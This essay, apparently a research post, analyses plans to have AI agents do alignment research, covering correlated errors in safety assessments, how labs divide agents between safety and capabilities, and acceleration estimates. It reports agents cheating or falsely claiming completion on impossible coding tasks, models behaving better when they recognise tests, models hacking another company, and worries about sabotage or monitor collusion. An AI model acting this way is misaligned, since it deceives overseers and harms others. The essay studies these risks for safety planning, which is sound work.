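Africa and Nguyen could see what was wrong with the agents' papers because they knew the questions well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at AISI, is about errors that even experts would miss. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next generation safe. At every stage, the agents and their human colleagues produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

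Even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, as the argument assumes, they could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. This is because the assessment depends on *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to supervise. Most people can't define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they can see whether it does. It is much harder to say what a model's good score on an honesty test implies about its behaviour once it has the power to do serious harm.

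Nobody can safely settle that question by giving the model such power and watching what it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, describes tasks like this as "unsafe to verify". Scientists in other fields also make large errors, but they can usually correct them later. For much of the 19th century, physicists accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. A developer who releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken safety assessment might learn of the mistake through a catastrophe.

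Human researchers make errors of this kind too. Bowkis and colleagues think that agents' errors will be harder to find, mainly because developers train agents on human approval, which tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. In the table of 1,000 claims, this would move the developer towards the last row, where reviewers accept half of the false results. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model under study. Later, agents may defend their results with arguments that humans can't follow, or invent flawed measures of safety that many other agents then optimise.

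There is some evidence that agents make false claims when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. But these figures include only the behavior that developers caught, so they don't measure how many errors get past reviewers. The case for a high rate of unnoticed errors is still mostly theoretical.

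### Ten good papers and a bad conclusion

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. For example, ten papers by agents might each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Say that the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the odds of scheming by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the chance falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose that, with the papers in hand, there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming becomes

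0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%

which is about 80 times higher. (All of these inputs are invented.) A thousand more papers based on the same theory wouldn't bring the figure below 2%, just as more agents can't find a result in their shared blind spot. One equally informative study that didn't depend on the theory would cut it to about 1%.

Agents are especially likely to create this problem because copies of a model share weights and training, and because they can write far more papers than humans can. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others may go unnoticed until they matter. Bowkis and colleagues add that a developer can't avoid the problem by asking an agent to choose the few most important papers, since the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

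Human researchers also share assumptions, so handing the assessment to people wouldn't make it reliable. But the calculation suggests that a human might contribute something additional agents can't by doing work that would remain valid even if the agents' favoured theory were false.

### What could make agents' work more trustworthy?

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* discusses two ways to train agents for tasks that are hard to supervise. One is to train them on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent's predictions won't either, and nobody can directly check how good the agent's new test is.

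The other is scalable oversight. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions helps if people can judge those questions more accurately than the whole. Some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how far experimental results from one model apply to another. Someone also has to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't deal properly with answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

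Several proposed experiments could show whether either approach works. Researchers could give non-experts a task that experts know how to judge, and see which kinds of AI help bring the non-experts closest to the right answer. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another, working with agents, tries to find them. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would leave people with much less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. Researchers would then measure how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone.

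Carlsmith is more hopeful about this problem in his essay. He mainly wants AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, and its work should be far easier to check than a superintelligence's. This is a good reason to expect progress in the next few years, but such agents could still produce overconfident safety assessments, since even the best human researchers can.

When a failure has a public benchmark, a computer scores the fix, so flawed human judgement has little effect on the score. Flawed judgement can still affect the choice of benchmarks, which made a large difference in Anthropic's August experiment.

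### Which results look most replaceable?

These considerations suggest a rough ranking for agents like those of 2026.

| Type of alignment result | How people can check it | Likely to be found anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a failure with several good benchmarks | Scores, plus an audit | Very likely |
| A proof of a precisely stated conjecture | Lean | Likely, if the proof is within a model's reach |
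| An experiment on a hypothesis that someone has already stated | Repeat it and test its predictions | Fairly likely |
| An answer to an open-ended empirical question | Expert review and further experiments | Uncertain, and likely to improve with new models |
| A new way to measure a hidden property, such as honesty | Partly by experiment, partly by judgement | Less likely |
| A new account of how AI could cause a catastrophe | Mostly by argument | Unlikely to win belief in time |
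| A judgement that all the evidence makes a model safe to release | Mostly by argument, with no safe final test | Least likely in a correct and trusted form |

The work in the upper rows depends on someone having already chosen the right question. Human work on a fix for deception is easy to replace once good benchmarks exist, but recognising that a benchmark measures something else belongs in a much lower row. If a researcher's project combines both kinds of work, agents may soon reproduce most of her experiments but still miss her reason for running them.

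The word "found" in the last row can be misleading, because agents will certainly produce safety assessments. If they fail to find a fix for jailbreaks, the developer knows it still has a problem, but when they produce a convincing assessment that is wrong, it thinks it has an answer and may stop looking. A human who finds the error then prevents a release that would otherwise have gone ahead, and her work is so hard to replace because the agents appear to have succeeded.

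## Will agents be put to work on safety early enough?

An agent that could find a safety result won't find it if its developer has assigned it to improve the next model's coding instead. Most of the harms that alignment researchers hope to prevent would come from models above some level of capability, so the deadline for safety research is when developers reach that level. Agents that are good at research can help developers reach it sooner.

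Suppose that AI multiplies the pace of capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) by c, and the pace of safety research by s. A deadline that was D years away at the old pace is now D/c years away. The field's discovery rate for a given safety result rises from λ to sλ, so the chance that somebody finds it in time is

1 − e^(−λD · s/c)

Only the ratio of s to c matters. The table uses the same illustrative rate as before, 0.1 a year, and a deadline that was five years away at the old pace.

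| Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of safety research | Chance that someone finds the result in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39% |
| 2 times | None | 22% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 14% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 39% |
| 2 times | 10 times | 92% |

In the earlier example, 10,000 independent agents raised this chance to 99.6%, but only because the deadline stayed five years away. If agents speed up both kinds of research equally, the result is no more likely to arrive in time than without them. But any speed-up of safety research helps when the deadline is a calendar date, such as the day a law takes effect.

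### How companies might divide their agents

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2023 plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it with vast amounts of computing power. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published plans with a similar step.

One reason to doubt that companies will carry out this step on the scale they describe is that they already employ many people who could do alignment research, yet have most of their researchers work on capabilities. If it will make sense to put most human-level agents on alignment, why doesn't it make sense to put most humans on it now? The usual answer is competition, and that pressure won't go away when agents become as good as people. The leading company will probably still be only a few months ahead of the next one, and will have the same reason to keep prioritizing capabilities.

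How companies divide their resources today is better evidence of what they will do than a promise to shift resources to safety later. Companies could say that today's models aren't dangerous enough to justify such a shift, and that they will make it when models are. They may be sincere, but outsiders would have to trust them to change priorities when they would lose the most by doing so.

Figures published by Anthropic show that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety work, which includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that safety's share was about 12% within research driven by AI. If that is right, safety gets about twice as large a share of computing power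 in Anthropic's AI-driven research as in its research overall, which goes somewhat against the idea that companies will divide agents just as they divide everything else. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interprets the 12% as the share of all research computing that AI-driven work used. Most other news reports agree with Raj.

These shares probably understate the effort going into safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic calls them conservative, and that some safety research relies more on people than on computing power. The shares also don't show how many agents work on safety. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If agents were allocated in the same proportions as computing power,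 a 6% share would put 1,800 of them on safety, and a 12% share would put 3,600. Even the lower number is 200 times larger than the team of nine that beat the human baseline in April, although many of these agents may be doing routine engineering.

### Is a small share enough?

A company that always spends 5% of its resources on alignment will get much more alignment research as its agents improve, so some people think a constant share could be enough for safety to keep pace. In the model above, if both kinds of research respond equally to extra labour, a constant share speeds them up equally and the chance stays at 39%. The same share would then be enough only if it would have been enough without agents.

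But the two kinds of research may respond differently. Capabilities researchers often have to wait for large training runs, and a thousand more agents can't do much about a shortage of chips. Many safety experiments are small, so extra labour may help them more. A common formula in economics makes output proportional to

labour^a · compute^(1 − a)

where a larger a means that labour matters more. Say that agents multiply the labour in both fields by 100 while computing power for experiments stays the same. If a is 0.3 for capabilities and 0.6 for safety, capabilities research speeds up about 4 times and safety research about 16 times. The chance of finding the result in time rises to 86%. If safety gets a smaller share of the agents, so that its labour grows only 30 times, the chance is still 62%. These exponents are invented, and nobody has measured them for safety research.

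Weak evidence suggests that labour isn't the main limit on capabilities research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Waiting for computing power could explain part of the difference. The employees may also have exaggerated, and METR gives their answers little weight because they came from casual polls on Slack.

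Safety agents need computing power even if the experiments they run use little. A company short of chips would have to take some from capabilities work to run more safety agents, and competitive pressure would affect that decision too.

A company might more easily accept a temporary change, such as reserving each new model for safety research for the first month before using it to improve capabilities. One month with all of the agents provides as much agent time as almost 17 months with 6% of them. The benefit would be smaller than that ratio, because some experiments can't be rushed and so many agents starting at once would duplicate a lot of work. But it would come when the new model was most likely to find something that older models had missed.

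### Which kinds of research will agents speed up first?

Even if agents are assigned to safety, they could be less useful there than in capabilities research. One forecaster tried to predict this by asking in what order ten research areas would reach a tenfold speed-up, meaning ten years of progress in one year.

The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and took a weighted average, where a higher score means the area is easier to speed up. The heaviest weights, 2.5 each, went to how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded and how little the work depends on computing power. The need for original insight had a weight of 1.5, and the length of tasks had a weight of 1. The other factors were companies' incentive to automate the work (0.5), the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage it (0.4) and the amount of available data (0.2). To produce the scores, the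 forecaster skimmed papers in each area and combined their own judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

| Research area | Type | Ease of judging success | Freedom from limits on computing power | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (the software around a model) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Generating training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
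| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a scheming model can do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Better pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

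The capabilities areas average 6.4 and the safety areas 5.2, so the forecaster expects most capabilities research to speed up first. The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Ease of judging success favors capabilities by about 1.2 points, and freedom from limits on computing power favors safety by about 1.1. Most of the remaining gap comes from the need for insight, the risk of sabotage and companies' incentives. The weight on computing power would have to more than double to make the averages equal, so the conclusion isn't very fragile.

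The scores don't translate into time, so a gap of 1.2 points might mean a few months or several years. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and has little confidence in the weights. The exercise also leaves out how well agents can work in parallel and where they would have to wait for people.

The length of tasks may favour safety more than these scores suggest. Once models can do tasks that take a week, capabilities researchers need week-long tests to see whether a change has made a model better at them. Work on training efficiency is an exception, as is work on pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. Safety researchers can't safely run their most natural long test, which is to give a model real power, so they already use shorter substitutes that agents may be able to run sooner.

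Experience in 2026 also suggests that areas are too broad a unit for this forecast. Scalable oversight has the second-lowest score in the table, but it includes weak-to-strong supervision, where Anthropic's agents did well because a server could score every attempt. Fixing known failures, which Anthropic's agents did in August, isn't one of the ten areas but would probably rank high. Some safety work could therefore speed up as early as capabilities research, while other work in the same area speeds up only years later.

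### Lermen's case for an unequal speed-up

Lermen argues more generally that automation favours capabilities. An agent improving a model's coding can check its progress on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, where the best models' scores rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. A model's honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score.

Lermen points out that a model may also behave better because it has noticed it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test about 1% of the time, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved modestly more often. An agent trying to raise a safety score could therefore succeed by making a model better at recognising tests. A model can't fake the ability to solve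 a hard coding problem in the same way.

People also have to read more of the safety work. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would write about 10,000 times as much text each day as a thousand full-time researchers could read. This matters less when a score is enough to judge a result, but many safety findings need expert judgement, and for those the time people have for reading limits the speed-up. An AI reviewer could help, but Lermen notes that developers would first need one they can trust, which is itself a goal of alignment research.

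The argument is strongest for results about hidden properties of models, and weaker for the many safety problems that researchers can turn into a benchmark. Lermen doesn't estimate how large the difference in speed would be. Capabilities research may also be less far ahead than it looks. METR warns that the index it used for Anthropic's models covers tasks that are easy to check and could overstate how much the models have improved.

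### When safety costs the most

The *safety tax* is how much a developer has to invest in safety to keep a system safe. Agents lower the tax if they speed up safety research first and raise it if they speed up capabilities research first, because developers then reach dangerous systems with less safety research done.

The tax could plausibly be highest for systems that are somewhat more capable than people. Systems at about the human level would struggle to build an independent base of power or a secret AI laboratory, so they have fewer ways to cause a global catastrophe. By the time much more capable systems exist, earlier agents may have worked out most of the theory and practice of keeping them safe. Systems between these two levels would be powerful enough to be very dangerous while the methods for controlling them were still immature.

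One field could move far ahead of another in that same period, because agents may be superhuman at research with clear scores and still mediocre at research that requires philosophical judgement. Before then, people still do much of the work in every field, so no field can move much faster than the rest. Afterwards, agents can do almost any kind of research, and progress depends mostly on how companies divide them among fields. Safety could be the field that moves ahead, but the agents' need for clear scores makes that less likely.

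This picture is speculative, but a lag could have severe effects. If capabilities research speeds up tenfold two years before safety research does, capabilities will advance as much in those two years as they would have in 20 years at the old pace. A safety result needed by the end of that progress would have an 86% chance of arriving in time if both fields stayed at human speed, but an 18% chance with the lag. Human researchers would have to produce any results that agents can't yet help with before or during those two years.

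### How much AI research does AI do now?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system would identify a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

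In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated at automation level AL3 or above, and none at AL5. For these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One copy of Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and another rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, both copies could make the same mistake.

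The 26% covers research and development as a whole, so the figure for safety could be much lower. It also measures who does the work, which is little evidence of whether research has become faster. Even at AL4, a person still writes the prompt, so an agent that leads a task will look for a safety result only after someone has decided to ask for it.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that number. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

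Earlier estimates were lower. About six weeks before, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's safety and capability report on the model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anyone judging the pace from public models alone would therefore have thought deadlines were further away than they were.

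Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

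If the speed-up is real and lasts, a deadline that was five years away at the old pace is now two and a half years away. The chance of finding the illustrative result in time falls from 39% to 22% unless safety research has sped up too. It probably has somewhat, since Anthropic's safety researchers can also use Claude. If their work goes 1.5 times as fast, the chance is 31%. The 1.5 figure is a guess, because METR measured only capabilities.

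### How soon could agents take over?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. Such an intern does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028 and wants it to advance both deep learning and alignment. Including alignment in the target is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to assigning any particular share of its agents to alignment work.

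METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following twelve months, though it had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and wasn't confident in this conclusion. McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agrees that development could accelerate further by default. He also cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

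For safety, the important period begins when agents can do most alignment research and ends when models become dangerous. Acceleration shortens this period. In Lermen's simplest model, AI's research ability C grows in proportion to itself, so dC/dt = kC, and going from C₁ to C₂ takes ln(C₂/C₁)/k years. If three doublings separate useful alignment agents from dangerous models, developers would have two years to use the agents on safety at eight months per doubling, and one year at four months per doubling. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data or a shortage of chips could prevent this kind of growth. Those limits would give safety agents more time, especially if they slowed capabilities research more than safety research.

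### Pauses and safety agents

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A pause in capabilities research postpones every deadline that depends on capabilities, but how much this helps depends on whether safety agents can keep working during it.

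If a company stops training its most capable models but leaves its existing agents running, most safety work can continue. The agents in Anthropic's main experiments in April and August trained only small open models. A pause on tool use would be much more restrictive, because agents can't run experiments without executing code. The company's safety agents would have to stop along with the rest unless it exempted them.

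With the earlier illustrative rates, human researchers alone have about a 5% chance of finding a given result during a six-month pause. If 10,000 independent agents keep searching alongside them, the chance is 42%. This is a strong reason to exempt safety agents from the pause, but a company that paused because its agents broke into another company's systems has a good reason not to, since a safety agent built on the same model with the same tools could do the same. The company could compromise by running safety agents on an older model that it trusts more. Claude Sonnet 5's work on the stronger Opus 4.8 in August suggests that weaker agents could still do useful safety work during a pause.

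## What is a human result worth before the agents arrive?

Suppose that a researcher finishes an alignment result today, and that the rest of her field would have found it at a rate of 0.1 a year. Without agents, the others would have needed 10 years on average, so she makes the result available 10 years sooner. Now suppose that agents arrive in three years and raise everyone else's rate to 1.1 a year. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the other rates, dates and probabilities in the calculations below.)

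In the three years before the agents arrive, the others would spend (1 − e^(−0.3))/0.1 years looking for the result on average, or about 2.6 years. There is a 74% chance that they still haven't found it by then, and in that case the search goes on for another 11 months on average. If agents arrive after T years and add a rate A to the human rate λ, the formula is

expected acceleration = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ + e^(−λT)/(λ + A)

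which here gives about 3.3 years. The agents have removed two-thirds of her acceleration three years before they arrive. She still does much better than someone who finds an equally hard result after they arrive, who would bring it forward by only 11 months.

### Adding a deadline

If the result has to arrive by year 4 to prevent some harm, the chance that everyone else misses that date matters too. For a deadline D that comes after the agents do, the chance is

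e^(−λT − (λ + A)(D − T))

and the agents cut it from 67% to 25%. The value of her result is b times the expected acceleration before the deadline, plus H times this chance. The table assumes that preventing the harm is worth as much as 20 years of using the result, so b is 1 and H is 20.

| Agents | Expected acceleration before the deadline | Chance that everyone else misses it | Value of her result |
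|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 67% | 16.7 |
| Arrive in year 3 | 3.0 years | 25% | 8.0 |
| Arrive in year 3, with a 50% chance of a shared blind spot | 3.2 years | 46% | 12.3 |
| Arrive three months before the deadline | 3.3 years | 52% | 13.7 |

The agents barely change the acceleration, because they work for at most the last of the four years. Almost all of her loss in value comes from the others now being more likely to meet the deadline without her. She keeps most of the value if the agents may have a blind spot or arrive too late to do much.

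Uncertainty about when agents will arrive also makes her result more valuable. If they are equally likely to come in year 2 or year 4, the average is still three years, but the chance that everyone else misses the deadline rises from 25% to 38%. It rises because agents coming a year late would add 42 points to that chance, while agents coming a year early would take off only 16.

How long agents can work before the deadline may depend on politics. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes scenarios with different amounts of political will. Strong international cooperation could give developers ten years for safety work. The US government might secure one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might have only its lead over competitors, perhaps two to nine months. If all of that time comes after agents arrive in year 3, the chance that nobody else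 finds the result is 62% with two months, 32% with nine months and 3% with three years. Early human results are therefore worth most where political will is weakest, provided that somebody there would use them. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has only limited computing power for reducing the risk, so a safety method that needs a lot of it might go unused.

The value of the result depends only partly on how fast the researcher works. If she needs two years to finish, her result is worth 6.2, compared with 8.0 if she had it today. Her expected acceleration falls from 3.0 years to 1.2, but the chance that she makes the difference at the deadline stays at 25%, because her finishing date doesn't affect whether the others meet the deadline. If the result has no use except to prevent the harm, b is 0 and she gains nothing by finishing early. Starting early still helps, because delays could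 otherwise make her miss the deadline.

### Does the same discount apply to every field?

People who study s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) often hear that their research can wait. The argument is that aligned AIs can do the research later if alignment goes well, and that there is little hope of shaping the future if it goes badly.

In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, DiGiovanni replies that anyone who accepts this argument should also discount alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic already plan to delegate alignment work to AIs, arguably including the hardest parts. To do this, they need AIs that pose little or no risk of taking over, but not a complete solution to alignment. One reader answered that they already discount alignment research for this reason.

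Consistency requires using the same formula for both fields, but the formula can give different answers. If an s-risk result isn't needed until year 10, and alignment goes well enough for agents to work on it from year 3, the chance that everyone else misses the deadline is about 0.03%, compared with 25% for the alignment result due in year 4. Some alignment results aren't urgent either, and a method useful only for systems that developers will build in year 10 gets the same 0.03%.

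DiGiovanni's argument therefore works best against people who treat alignment as a single urgent problem. The discussion of the post includes the concession that alignment work is probably more likely to affect the chance of misalignment than s-risk work is to affect the chance of an s-risk, but also the claim that people overstate this gap. The discount for late deadlines is also sensitive to assumptions in both fields. A 10% chance that agents have a blind spot raises the 0.03% to nearly 4%.

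### Results that developers need before they can use agents

Developers need some results before they can use agents safely, so humans have to produce those results first. If a company can't tell whether its agents would sabotage safety research, it can't settle the question by giving it to the same agents and trusting their answer.

A result that lets a developer trust its agents can be worth far more than its direct use suggests. Suppose there are 100 alignment results to find, each with the rates above and a deadline in year 4. If the developer can trust its agents from year 3, the field finds about 75 of them in time. If it can never trust them, people working alone find about 33. A method that establishes trust by year 3 is therefore worth 42 other results. A six-month delay in finding the method reduces the total by 16, to 59, and a one-month delay reduces it by two.

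The order in which researchers develop safety techniques matters for the same reason. Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two examples in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. A model that knows it is being tested may fake good behaviour, so developers need ways to measure or reduce that awareness before they can rely on alignment tests. Developers also plan to have a trusted model monitor an untrusted one, and they first need evidence that the two wouldn't collude. He advises starting with the assumptions that later work depends on.

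A developer can use an agent before fully trusting it, which narrows the exception. It can give the agent limited access and check its work closely, or have an older model it already trusts help test the new one. Hobbhahn hopes that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe. People would then have to establish trust in the first model without such help, but each later model would need less new human work. If trust in one generation is mistaken, however, every later generation that relied on it is suspect too.

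### Which work can wait?

One safety researcher, who worked on interpretability and on detecting unusual activity inside models, worried that it was the wrong time to do either. Future AI could probably do much of this work, and developers might not strictly need the results to use the first such systems safely. If both are true, it makes sense to wait until AI can do the work much faster. People could instead develop less speculative techniques for using early systems safely, such as tests of whether a company's safeguards would stop a scheming model. They could also work on problems that later systems will need solved but that early AI will do little to help with.

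A more general version of this argument says when anyone should postpone a project. Let T be the time until a new research technology arrives, d the time the project would take with it, and U the time until someone first uses the result. If

T + d ≤ U

then starting now gains nothing. Suppose someone could work out in five years how best to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. If a technology that speeds up research arrives long before anyone can get to Uranus, the study can wait for it.

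Alignment research rarely fits this rule exactly. Most results have some use before the deadline, so b isn't 0, and nobody knows T or U precisely. Suppose that a project would take two years by hand and three months with agents, and that its result has to be ready by year 4. If agents arrive in year 3, then by the rule a researcher should wait. But if they don't arrive until year 4, waiting for them would make her miss the deadline. It would be better to wait until year 2, the last point at which she could still finish by hand, and decide then, when she will know more about when agents are coming and what they can do. She should leave some margin, since research often overruns.

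Waiting can also free up time for other work. One argument for scheduling research around automation compares two researchers. The first spends seven months on one big project. The second finishes ten small projects in six months, then completes the big one in two more with the help of better agents. She has eleven results instead of one, and finishes the big project only a month later. If the better agents don't appear, though, the big project still takes her seven months, and she finishes it in month 13. If the deadline falls in month 10, she has only the ten small results, and waiting was the better choice only if they are worth more than the big one.

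The researcher who worried about interpretability also gave two reasons for caution. First, conceptual research is hard to do without experimental results to guide it, so people may need to run some experiments now, even if agents could later run the same ones easily. These experiments would still be quite different in kind and amount from those a researcher would run if experiments were the main product. Second, forecasts of what AI will automate first aren't reliable enough to justify a completely different mix of projects.

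The second reason is strong because postponing a project is right only if two forecasts are both correct. If a researcher is 80% sure that agents will soon be able to do the work, and 80% sure that nobody needs it before then, the chance that both are true is 64% if the two are independent, so about one such decision in three would be a mistake. Better data would help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour.

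Waiting is also safer for one researcher than for a whole field, because agents build on published human research, as Anthropic's agents did in August. A researcher who postpones her project relies on others to keep publishing.

### Sorting problems by what agents can do with them

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* is mainly about whether human understanding adds to agents' work or multiplies it. In a reply to it, one reader sorted the problems worth working on before crunch time, the short period when very capable AI exists but its developer hasn't yet deployed it safely:

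| What people could work on now | Reader's example |
|---|---|
| Problems they have to solve before AI can speed up research safely and usefully | Scalable oversight |
| Problems that AI will do little to speed up | Very conceptual questions, policy |
| Hard problems that a few years of work could turn into ones AI can speed up | The theoretical research of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) |

In interpretability, for example, people could turn a hard problem into one suited to agents. AI may struggle to decide what counts as a good explanation of a network's behaviour, but once people have defined this precisely, they can safely use AI to search for explanations that meet the definition. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are proposed definitions of this kind.

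The definition of an explanation has to be right, or agents will produce thousands of explanations that meet it and mislead people. If it is right, its value grows with the number of agents that use it, because each further explanation takes them so little work. Human work usually becomes easier to replace as agents improve, but this kind of work becomes more valuable until agents can write good definitions themselves.

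Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) supports the idea that being able to check work makes a large difference. Companies can train models directly on tasks that are easy and cheap to check. An agent that can check its own progress can also keep working and fix its mistakes, so it may be able to finish even very long tasks. Both effects apply to safety work that has a good score. There is therefore reason to start creating reliable scores now, while ideas for raising existing ones can often wait.

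The reader who sorted the problems thinks working on scalable oversight is usually a better choice than working on one's own favourite question. A year spent on that question will make someone better at supervising agents on it later, but the reader doesn't expect a shortage of such supervisors to last as long as the company's inability to run its most powerful models safely. Better oversight would help the company run those models safely, and would also help with everyone else's favourite question.

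Another participant objected that comparing the risk of different models makes no sense when nobody can measure it, and that only fundamental research could change this. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 99%. The reader replied that experts should disagree much less about a particular model in a particular deployment after extensive testing, and that it is enough for a company's safety team to be equally worried by two plans. This makes the comparison usable, but the team can still be wrong about both plans. The objection remains serious for any method justified mainly by the risk it removes.

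### Practising on models that aren't dangerous yet

One can also argue for working now while accepting that most current experiments teach us little about dangerous AI, because it doesn't exist yet. On this view, about 90% of the real work will come after a company has trained its first model capable of catastrophe and before it starts using the model internally. The company will then have few safety researchers, perhaps far fewer than the whole field has today, and each day of delay might cost it a billion dollars in revenue, so it would be worth spending months now to save days or even hours then.

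One view is that experiments on today's models could save time later, even though the exact numbers in a paper would matter very little. If method A worked better than method B on a weak model, a company short of time can try A first. It can also reuse the software that researchers built for the experiment. The field also learns who is good at what, so the right people can start immediately.

Critics replied that a bad experiment can do harm, because researchers may become confident in a wrong theory and then overlook a fatal problem. Learning the result of an irrelevant experiment would never harm a perfectly rational reader, who would ignore it. The view's proponent accepted the criticism, and thought that junior researchers in particular read too much into results and mistake senior researchers' caveats for modesty. One critic thought that even senior researchers read too much into results,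 because they were often not measuring what they thought they were.

The balance depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose an experiment has a 60% chance of saving the company two days and a 10% chance of misleading it into ten days of wasted work. On average, it saves 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.2 days. If the chance of misleading the company rises to 12%, the average gain disappears. The experiment can still be worthwhile if it yields useful software, which can save time even when the result is misleading.

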